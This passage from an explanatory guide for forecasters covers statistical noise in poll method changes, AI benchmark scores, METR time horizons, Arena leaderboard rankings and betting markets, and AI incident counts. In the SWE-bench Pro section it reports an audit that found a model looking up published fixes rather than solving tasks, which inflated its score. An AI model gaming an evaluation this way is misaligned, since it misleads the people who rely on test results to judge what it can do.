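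The extra error disappears if the bridge ran when the baseline was taken, because the new-method half of the bridge serves as the baseline and the comparison involves only two polls. Michigan's 46.3 for June 2022 works this way. Avoiding the extra error is the strongest reason for a pollster to start the new method long before dropping the old one.

A bridge becomes less reliable over time. A correction for religion based on Pew's 2014 test would have been close to zero for most items, and wrong a few years later. Michigan's gap was 3.7 points in June 2022 and 6.6 in the university's later estimate, though some of that difference may be noise because the early web samples were small. Allen suggests that business surveys could drift similarly even with unchanged wording, since companies that once had reasons to play down their AI use may now feel pressure to report it.

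For some questions, no adjustment can make phone and web results comparable. The University of Michigan asks people whether they expect their income to rise, fall or stay the same. The share who answered "the same" ranged from 22% to 29% by phone and from 18% to 62% on the web, and the two versions of the measure had a correlation of only 0.14. The university told users to treat them as separate series.

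A wording change that changes what counts, like the Census Bureau's, is even harder to correct for. If the Census Bureau had asked a random half of businesses the old question in November 2025, it would have measured the gap between the two questions' results precisely for that month. But a firm that uses AI in production also uses it in at least one business function, so the gap depends on how many firms use AI only for functions such as marketing and accounts. That number will change as AI spreads, and a correction from November 2025 would be out of date within a year or two.

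## Repeated tests of AI models: how much benchmark scores vary

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. The few dozen or few hundred tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the many that could have been written, much as the thousand people in a poll are a sample of all adults, so the standard error formula for polls works here too. Unlike a new poll, which surveys new people, a benchmark gives every model the same tasks.

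### Tasks as a sample

The scores that settled the AI 2025 survey's questions, as listed by Epoch AI, show how much the number of tasks matters.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the end of 2025 | Standard error | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition problems) | 40 | 82% | 6.1 points | ±11.9 |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 361 | 72.6% | 2.3 points | ±4.6 |
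| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to Python software) | 500 | 80.9% | 1.8 points | ±3.4 |

Cybench's 82% therefore means that the model's success rate on cybersecurity competitions in general could be anywhere from 70% to 94%. That range doesn't apply to a question about whether the Cybench score itself will reach 85%, because next year's test will use the same 40 tasks. Only differences between runs and between test set-ups can move that score past 85% by luck.

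Comparing two models on the same tasks also reduces the noise in the difference between their scores. Suppose an old model solves 80% of 500 tasks and a new one solves 83%. If they had taken separate tests of 500 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.8 points. On the same test, only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails add noise. If 9% of the tasks are solved only by the new model and 6% only by the old one, the variance of the difference is (0.15 − 0.03²) / 500 and the margin falls to 3.4 points, which is still slightly more than the three-point gain.

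Related tasks make a score less precise than the number of tasks suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends grouping related questions and calculating the standard error from the groups, and reports that the result can be more than three times the simple one. The effect works like a poll's design effect. With m tasks in each group, it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ runs from 0, when success on one task tells you nothing about the others in its group, to 1, when a model solves either all of them or none. One of Miller's examples is MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Take 250 problems in ten languages each, which makes 2,500 questions. A model that can solve a problem in French can usually solve it in German, so ρ might be 0.7. The design effect is then 7.3, and the 2,500 questions are worth about 340 independent ones.

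### The same model, run again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run code). Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words.

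A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks is more variation than it may sound. If the attempts are independent, it requires at least 225 tasks that the model solves about half the time, or even more tasks with less even odds. Either these models have close to even odds on a large part of the benchmark, or something disturbs whole runs at once. If nothing disturbs whole runs, averaging five of them would cut the standard deviation to 0.7 points.

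The computer a benchmark runs on can affect the score of a whole run. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 coding tasks, using the same surrounding software, with six different allowances of memory and processing power. The model scored six points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest.

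Under the strictest set-up, the system killed any program that exceeded its resource allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of attempts failed because of equipment faults. Tripling the allowance cut these faults to 2.1% but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose almost four points while faults fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources had made the benchmark easier, because the model could now install large software packages and run heavy tests. In a smaller version of the experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

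Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the test set-ups match. The company sells models that compete on these leaderboards, but its advice also casts doubt on its own narrow leads.

The software around the model can affect scores far more. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserved its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less ($19,000 instead of $26,000). A question on whether any model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would resolve either way on the same model, depending on which software the criteria allowed.

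A model's score also depends on whether it can access the internet during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the project's history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, though neither model had become worse at programming.

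Testers sometimes leave tasks out as well. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

### The best score by any model

Many questions ask for the highest score that any model has reached by a date. This adds a bias that a question about one named model doesn't have. Suppose several equally good models take a test, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of σ to each score. The expected top score is above the true level by 1.16σ for five models, 1.87σ for twenty and 2.51σ for a hundred. If σ is 1.5 points, the top score is on average 1.7 points too high with five models and 3.8 points too high with a hundred.

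The record can therefore keep rising even when the models don't improve. If five models have taken a test and twenty more, no better than the first five, take it during the year, the chance that the record is broken is 20/25, or 80%, whatever the size of σ. Requiring the new record to beat the old one by two points cuts the chance to just over 20%. The count should include every setting of a model that a developer tried before publishing the best result, but outsiders seldom know how many there were.

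*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme, illustrates this well because its scores are close to chance. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, and models then had to pick the one that a researcher preferred from each of 92 pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, which is 1.9 standard errors above chance and close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

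Nineteen coins would do about as well. The best of them would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, and the worst model scored about 41%. The chance that at least one coin would reach 60% is about two in five. (This assumes that the models' guesses are independent. If the models tend to make the same choices, their best score would typically be a little lower.)

The pairs also overlap. They use only 50 proposals, and some appear in as many as ten pairs, a cap set after one proposal turned up in 40 of 166 pairs. If the overlap raises the variance by 50%, Fable 5's lead over chance shrinks to 1.6 standard errors.

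There is some evidence that Fable 5 has real skill here. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, more than three standard errors above chance. Its 60% overall score therefore implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, probably because models favoured whichever proposal answered the prompt better, although the rubric told them not to. Hiding the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

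Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. That is another reason to treat the 60% as partly luck when setting a threshold for the next record.

The human score to beat is also uncertain. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The figure is 83% if we count only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. Anyone writing a question about when a model will "match human experts on TASTE" has to specify whether the threshold is 77% or 83%.

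Picking the best of several attempts can also raise a human baseline. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments on eight tasks that represent AI research. The baseline for each task was the best attempt among at least two human experts, so it is probably higher than a typical expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 still beat it, matching the experts' results with 2.3 times less computing, but with only eight tasks the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

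TasteVal also shows that a trend can depend on the measure used. The computing advantage of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by the quality of the final result, the same models show no acceleration, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the *50% time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Forecasters like the measure partly because it has no ceiling of 100%.

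METR gives the model several attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.

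The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest at that time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes, so which model held the record depended on the success rate.

Those two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.6. The curve is so flat that raising success from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length doubles the horizon. METR's original set had 170 tasks, but only 14 took people eight hours or more, and the standard error of a success rate near 50% on 14 tasks is 13 percentage points. So the published 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is eleven times the lower, or three and a half doublings, which is about two years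 of progress at the 2025 paper's doubling time of seven months.

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its task groups, tasks and attempts, so they already account for clustering. They are too wide for comparing two models, though, because an unusually easy set of long tasks would raise both models' estimates.

In January 2026 METR brought out a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and new testing software. It then estimated the horizons of older models again:

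- Opus 4.5 rose to about 5 hours 20 minutes, and its interval narrowed to roughly 3 to 12 hours.
- GPT-5 rose by about 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to around three and a half hours.
- A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 fell by more than half.

Although the models hadn't changed, a question about whether GPT-5's horizon exceeds three hours would resolve NO on the old version of the test and YES on the new one. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which steepened the trend and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from about five and a half months to a little over four. Anyone who had forecast a date by extending the old trend line would have had to redo the forecast.

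Adding longer tasks helped METR only briefly. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Few of the 228 tasks are longer than 14.5 hours, so the upper end of the interval depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR still assesses the strongest models, and the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released in November. But a question about the time horizon of a model this capable needs to specify the task-set version, the success rate, and how to resolve a result such as "at least 20 hours". If the threshold is less than double the current record, the outcome depends mostly on which long tasks METR has.

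### When the test itself changes

METR published its old and new estimates separately, so question writers could choose between them. Benchmarks often keep their name while their contents change. OSWorld tests whether a model can use an ordinary computer. Its developers fixed faulty tasks in 2025 and released the corrected set as OSWorld-Verified. Scores from before and after the fixes are not directly comparable, because some tasks that no model could pass became passable.

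Epoch AI even revised the score for the end of 2025, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The 6.3-point difference is almost three standard errors for a test of 361 tasks. Anyone who used 66.3% as the baseline for a 2026 question with a 70% threshold would have written a question that was already answered.

By 2026 there was also an OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it, at about 40 minutes a task, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at about 75 minutes. Astra's score happens to match the 2025 score on the older test. A resolver who compared those two scores directly would conclude that AI had made no progress at using computers in a year, although Astra did better than Sol on the new test in about half the time.

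Faulty tasks can also cap a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If most of those reject correct solutions, a model that doesn't look up answers would stop improving near 70%, and repairing the tasks could then suddenly raise every score by a large amount.

Changing which tasks count can also shift a score. The 2025 result on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts. That result came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the problems. Epoch AI's estimated maximum scores for all seven problems average 1.82, but the average for five ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are left out.

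### How far apart two scores must be

When two models take the same version of a test, the score gap needed to show a real difference depends mainly on the number of tasks and how often the models disagree. The table assumes one run each and disagreement on 15% of tasks, or 40% for TASTE, where both models are largely guessing. Following Anthropic's advice, the last column adds a further independent error of three points for possible differences in set-up.

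| Test | Tasks | Gap needed, same set-up | Gap needed, set-up unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 12 points | 12 points |
| TASTE | 92 | 13 points | 13 points |
| OSWorld | 361 | 4 points | 5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |

On a test with several hundred tasks, five points is a reasonable minimum margin, and a two-point lead is little evidence of a real difference. Changing the software around the model can shift scores by much more than three points, as on ARC-AGI-3. No threshold allows for that, so the criteria have to name the software. If the question is about the best score by any model, a five-point margin also covers much of the upward drift in the record, but a second run of the winning model is a better safeguard because any luck in the first run doesn't carry over.

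Benchmarks have one large advantage over polls because AI has been improving quickly. During 2025 the best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82% and the best OSWorld score from 24.5% to 72.6%, gains many times larger than any margin in the table. Noise becomes a serious problem once the best scores get close to the maximum. Starting from 82%, a detectable gain on Cybench would require about 94%, or 38 of its 40 tasks, which would leave a question almost no room to show progress.

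## Model leaderboards and the betting markets that resolve on them

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) scores AI models against each other, so there is no maximum score. Visitors type in a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet real money on events, run monthly markets on which company or model will top Arena's leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports about $200 million in trades on Polymarket's markets between August 2025 and October 2026.

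### How votes become scores

Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. Arena turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It gives every model a score R and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The software then finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. A 100-point lead over another model means winning 64% of contests against it, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Only the differences between scores matter, so Arena has to choose a reference point. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), it set an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points, and it counted a tie as half a win for each side.

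Giving each model a single score is a simplification. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Voters seem to judge near-copies on the few details where they differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking, so it matters more for questions about how often a new version beats the old one than for questions about which model ranks first.

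### Intervals, rank and style control

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the votes many times and recalculating the scores each time. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a switch that month to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals. Arena also began giving less weight to pairings that appear often, so that models with few votes would be fairly represented, and this widened the intervals. The reweighting addresses a known weakness of Bradley-Terry rankings. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports that these rankings were accurate only when each model had the same number of comparisons, and that a newcomer could look stronger than it was.

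LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the scoring code, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. In it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, with an interval of about ±6.5 points and a standard error of 3.3. Grok 4, a newer model, scored 1,093, with an interval of ±15 points and a standard error of 7.6.

LMArena now publishes two kinds of rank. The *raw rank* is a model's place when models are ordered by score, with no ties. The *rank spread* runs from the best to the worst place that the scores' confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. LMArena used to publish only this rank, which favored new models because their intervals were wide.

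Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is a stricter test than the margin of error on a change, which is used for polls. If each model's score has a standard error of 3.3 points, the intervals are separate only when the scores are 13 points apart, but the margin of error on the difference is 9 points. A lead of 10 or 12 points would count as a tie in the rank spread even though sampling error alone would seldom produce it.

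*Style control* is an adjustment to Arena scores that LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, added as an option because voters may reward the look of an answer. It includes the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items in the Bradley-Terry calculation, which estimates how much these features affect votes and scores each AI model with that effect removed. Arena has since made style control the default for its main text table, so the scores first shown there differ from those calculated without it.

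The intervals account only for random variation in which votes came in, not for changes in which votes Arena counts. Arena has made several such changes. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repetitive prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In May 2026 it added votes from a new source, ordinary chats that the site had converted into contests. These votes came from longer and harder prompts and favoured the model on the left, a bias that Arena had to correct. Arena warned that scores might "shift slightly" as it added older votes of this kind over the following month.

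### How fragile the top of the table is

Close contests are common on such leaderboards. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament for AI coding agents, ranked eleven entrants but found no statistically significant difference between any two adjacent ones at the 95% level, and six of the eleven could plausibly have been first.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* looks for the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. Dropping 29 of 57,477 votes (0.05%) changed the ranks even when they were based on confidence intervals. This is less alarming than it sounds because the 29 votes are hand-picked, and losing 29 at random would hardly matter. Any rule with a cut-off also has some pair of models close to it, where a few votes can change the result. If a model has 10,000 votes and wins half of them, luck typically moves its number of wins by 50, so a lead that 29 votes can erase is not secure.

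The result is more worrying for a betting market, because bettors have a reason to vote dishonestly. Arena makes this harder by discarding conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name and, since September 2025, by removing votes from users with anomalous voting patterns.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In trials on the real site, submitting several versions helped even when they were identical or nearly identical.

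Arena replied that the critique greatly overstated the effect. It argued that any sizeable gain has to come from a better model, and that identical models received scores within a reasonable confidence interval, which the critique had left out.

If ten identical versions of a model are tested, the highest score will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, which is 5 to 12 points at the standard errors in Arena's July 2025 example. Arena is right that a gain of 100 points would mostly reflect real differences between versions, because their true scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 to produce it. But the leads that decide the monthly markets are also about 5 to 12 points, so picking the highest score from identical versions could put the wrong company first.

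Companies still test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Since September 2025, Arena has marked these models' scores as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes work like a second run of a benchmark.

### How Polymarket's rules changed

Polymarket's August 2025 market, as carried by Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, resolved to the company whose model had the highest Arena score with style control off at noon Eastern Time on August 31. Ties went to the company that came first alphabetically. According to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?*, a parallel market with style control on followed in September. Google won both, but the parallel market drew only $302,000 in trades, compared with $2.9 million for the main one.

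| Market | Decided by | If level | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, August 2025 | Highest score, style control off | Alphabetical order of company | Another source if Arena closes for good |
| Company, September 2025, second version | Highest score, style control on | Alphabetical order of company | Same |
| Model, June 20, 2026 | Rank, style control off | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of model | Same |
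| Company, June 30, 2026 | Highest score, style control off | Alphabetical order of company | |
| Model, August 31, 2026 | Rank, with no adjustments | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of model | No AutoEval models; "Other" if Arena closes for good |
| Company, December 2026 | Rank, style control off | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order of company | No AutoEval models; "Other" if Arena closes for good |

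The two June rows come from Polymarket's *Best AI model on June 20?* and Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model*, so Polymarket used both wordings in the same month.

Putting rank before score can't change which model wins. The model with the highest score always has a raw rank of one, and its optimistic rank is also one because no other model's interval can lie wholly above its own. If others share that rank, the score breaks the tie. The same goes for Kalshi, which still uses the optimistic rank, labelled "Rank (UB)", and then the score. Without such a tie-break, "Will an OpenAI model rank first?" could resolve YES if any OpenAI model's interval reached the leader's.

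Using unrounded scores matters because Arena's table shows whole numbers. If two companies' best models were equally strong, their displayed scores would match in roughly 5% to 9% of months, depending on the number of votes. The 2025 wording broke such ties alphabetically, so Google would have beaten OpenAI.

The newer exclusions follow two changes at Arena. On July 14, 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that adjusts for factual accuracy, and on July 30 it introduced *AutoEval*, in which a program trained on past votes substitutes for human voters until enough people have voted. The rules of Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* exclude both by requiring "Adjustments: None" and ignoring models marked "AutoEval". Arena reports that AutoEval picks the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they are over 10 points apart, so it is least reliable in the close contests that decide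 these markets. Because of the AutoEval exclusion, a model released in the last days of a month may not count, however good it is.

### August 2025: Google, OpenAI and nine points

OpenAI's GPT-5 joined the text leaderboard on August 7, 2025. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* gave the scores with style control off as 1,471 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,462 for GPT-5. Another commenter noted that Google's price in the betting market had risen from about 25% to about 80% when GPT-5 was released, although Gemini had not changed.

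Some traders had apparently looked at the wrong table, Arena's default view with style control on, where GPT-5 seems to have been ahead. According to a news story on Magzter, day trader Foster McCoy noticed that people were misreading the ranking site, bet $4,500 on Gemini and made $10,000 within hours.

Nine points is a small lead. It means that voters would prefer Gemini to GPT-5 in 51.3% of contests. The commenter gave no intervals, but the July example allows an estimate. Suppose Gemini's standard error was 3.3 and GPT-5's, as a new model, was 7.6, like Grok 4's. The standard error of the gap is then

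√(3.3² + 7.6²) = 8.3 points

Gemini's 9-point lead was well inside the 16-point margin of error on the gap. The lead was 1.08 times the gap's standard error of 8.3 points, so the chance that GPT-5 was really ahead was about 14%. If GPT-5 already had enough votes to match Gemini's standard error, the chance falls to 3%. Both figures assume no prior knowledge of the two models. Traders had expected GPT-5 to do well, which would raise the chance a little.

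The August market, on which people had traded $7.5 million, resolved to Google. That was probably the right answer to the question as written. But "which company has the best AI model" had two answers that month, depending on a setting on Arena's page, and the evidence for either answer was only a slight preference among voters.

Google's position was weaker in the autumn. A table in LMArena's explanation of its ranks lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and three versions of Anthropic's Claude as contenders for first place. Polymarket's October market paid out on Google, but even if each Claude version had only a modest chance of being better than Gemini, the chance that at least one was better would be larger.

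### What a price says about capability

Jack Such, a spokesperson for Kalshi, told PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* that Kalshi's markets "serve as a source of truth" about AI model progress, among other things. There is a good case for the narrower claim that, when enough people trade, the prices are worth taking seriously as forecasts of what Arena's table will show. The rules specify the page, the setting and the minute, so anybody can look up the answer. Traders know that close scores can flip, and they can allow for it in the price. Those who misread the table lose money to those who read it properly, as happened within hours in August 2025.

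A betting market can display odds before anyone has traded. When Polymarket opened its market on individual models for August 31, 2026, the page showed four outcomes at 49%, 48%, 26% and 26%, which add up to 149%. The accompanying text described "strong trader support" for one version of Claude Opus 5, but the trading volume was $0.

Even a well-traded price measures how sure traders are about which company will be first, not the size of its lead. On November 24, 2026, the price for Google to be first at the end of the month was 97.25%. DeFi Rate lists Google's three best models at 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. The first would beat the second in only 51.6% of contests, but the order of the three made no difference to traders because all of them were Google's. A company can be almost certain to win the market when its best model is only slightly better than a rival's, provided that both models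 have plenty of votes and no company is about to release a new model.

Kalshi's markets are more exposed to noise because each contract names one model. Polymarket also had a market of this kind in August 2026, and at one point it priced Claude Opus 5 at 53% with its "high" reasoning setting and 45% with its "max" setting. Traders were almost sure that Claude Opus 5 would win but were nearly evenly split over the setting. A list of named models can also omit the winner, as Kalshi's did in July, September and October 2026, when every listed model lost.

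The same company often wins for months in a row. Google won from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. These streaks are better evidence of real differences than any single month, but weaker than fifteen independent results would be. An Arena score includes a model's earlier votes, so a lucky start can last into the following months.

The markets' definition of the best model can also differ a good deal from what other tests measure. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 that joined the text leaderboard in February 2026 won Kalshi's market every month from March to June. By the end of June, three newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, were on the same leaderboard, but none had overtaken it. The ranking, which was not adjusted for style, showed that people comparing two answers in a chat window still liked the older model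 at least as much. A reader who took the market as a measure of capability would have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress in four months.

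## Incident records: counting events that depend on who reports them

Forecasting questions about harm from AI usually resolve on a count, such as the number of incidents in a public database or crashes in a company's filings. A count varies by chance from year to year even when people report every event. Incident counts also depend on how hard people look for incidents, which can matter more than chance.

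### How much a count varies by luck

If people use an AI product n times a year and each use has a tiny chance p of causing an incident, then the number of incidents has a variance of n × p × (1 − p), by the same reasoning as for a poll. Because p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the variance is about n × p, the expected number of incidents. Statisticians call this the *Poisson* model. It means that the standard error of a count is roughly the square root of the count.

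A count of 100 incidents in a year therefore has a standard error of 10. For a change between two years, the variances add, so the standard error of a rise from 100 to 120 is √(100 + 120), or 14.8. The rise of 20 is 1.35 standard errors, and a rise at least that large would occur about 9% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed.

Small counts can still show large changes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists 10 incidents with a high impact on national security in 2023 and 29 in 2024. The difference of 19 is three times its standard error of 6.2, which would be strong evidence of a real change if incidents happened independently of each other.

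### Events that come in bursts

Incidents often don't happen independently. One product can cause many of them, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes about its 1,331 incidents involving children, and one election can lead to many deepfakes. A question writer can measure the extra variation this causes by dividing the variance of past counts by their average. The ratio is about 1 under the Poisson model and higher when incidents cluster.

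One example is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, publishes the number of new entries every quarter in *AI Incident Roundup*. The roundup for August to October 2025 listed 101 (Atherton, 2025). The February 2026 roundup listed 108 for the next quarter, the May roundup 109 and the August roundup 148.

- The average is 116.5, so the Poisson standard error would be 10.8.
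- The actual variance is 454, which makes the standard deviation 21.3.
- The ratio of variance to average is 454 / 116.5, or 3.9.

Some of that spread is growth, since each quarter's number is higher than the last. Measured around a straight line through the four numbers, the ratio falls to 1.5. Four quarters are too few to tell growth from bursts, so the cautious choice is the larger ratio. Multiplying the variance by 3.9 doubles every standard error:

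| Rise of 20% | Chance if the rate is unchanged, independent events | Chance if the rate is unchanged, events in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 30 | 25% | 37% |
| 100 to 120 | 9% | 25% |
| 400 to 480 | 0.4% | 9% |

With the same ratio, MIT's jump from 10 to 29 is only 1.5 standard errors.

A single ratio may not suit every size of count, because large counts often come with large bursts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, use the *negative binomial* model for deepfake incidents. It adds a term that grows with the square of the expected count μ:

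variance = μ + α × μ²

With α set at 1.5, a month with three expected incidents has a variance of 3 + 1.5 × 9 = 16.5. Its standard error is 4.1, compared with 1.7 if α were 0.

### How the AI Incident Database grows

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it belongs to a new incident or an existing one. The database covers alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated", so an unproven accusation is enough. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions.

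The most widely quoted annual totals come from Stanford's AI Index, which draws on the AIID. RockCyber gives them as 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, and 362 for 2025. The rise of 129 is 5.3 standard errors under the Poisson model and 2.7 with the larger spread. The increase in recorded incidents is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from more reporting.

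Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the total for a past year also keeps growing. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed for May to July 2026, 53 are dated before 2026, 41 of them from 2025. If Stanford counted its 362 incidents for 2025 before May, the 2025 total had reached at least 403 by the end of July. Only four of the 53 are from 2024. If both years' totals come from the same day's copy of the database, 2024 has therefore had an extra year to collect late reports.

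Some kinds of incident take longer to be reported than others. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and its report, while half of the deepfake incidents since 2021 were reported within a day. The chart of reporting lag described in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* measures only the time to the first published report, and editors may take months more to add the incident. Four of the 148 incidents have no date, and two are dated January 1, 2020, which looks like a placeholder.

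### How the OECD's software sorts the news

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that reads the news automatically. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and passes on those that mention AI, about 1,000 events a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into *incidents*, where AI led to harm, and *hazards*, where it plausibly could.
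3. The larger model then sorts each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any duplicates.

Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event. A lawsuit that makes news at its filing, its hearing and its settlement could be counted three times.

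The OECD adopted this method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning software, and began relabelling its earlier records to match. Anyone comparing 2023 with 2025 needs to know whether the 2023 figures are original or relabelled. The methodology page gives two rates of growth, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

The hazard label is broad enough to include warnings about AI. Five of the nine entries dated December 2, 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describe such warnings, from people including Elon Musk and the Greek prime minister. In September, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives called for slower AI development, and the monitor listed this as a hazard twice on the same day, under two headlines. A question about the combined total of incidents and hazards would thus move towards YES when AI companies call for more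 caution.

The incident total on the OECD page was about 17,629 in a copy with entries up to September 14, 2026, about 17,048 in one with entries up to September 16, and about 19,565 in one with entries up to December 2. Merging or relabelling old entries could explain the drop in September. A question that asks whether the total will "reach" a number could therefore resolve YES one day and fail the same test a few days later.

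Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

| Record | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| OECD monitor, matching entries (United States) | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

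The number of people harmed is even less certain. Two entries for 2025 raised the AIID's estimated harm from two cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025. One covers an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

### Counts that follow the search

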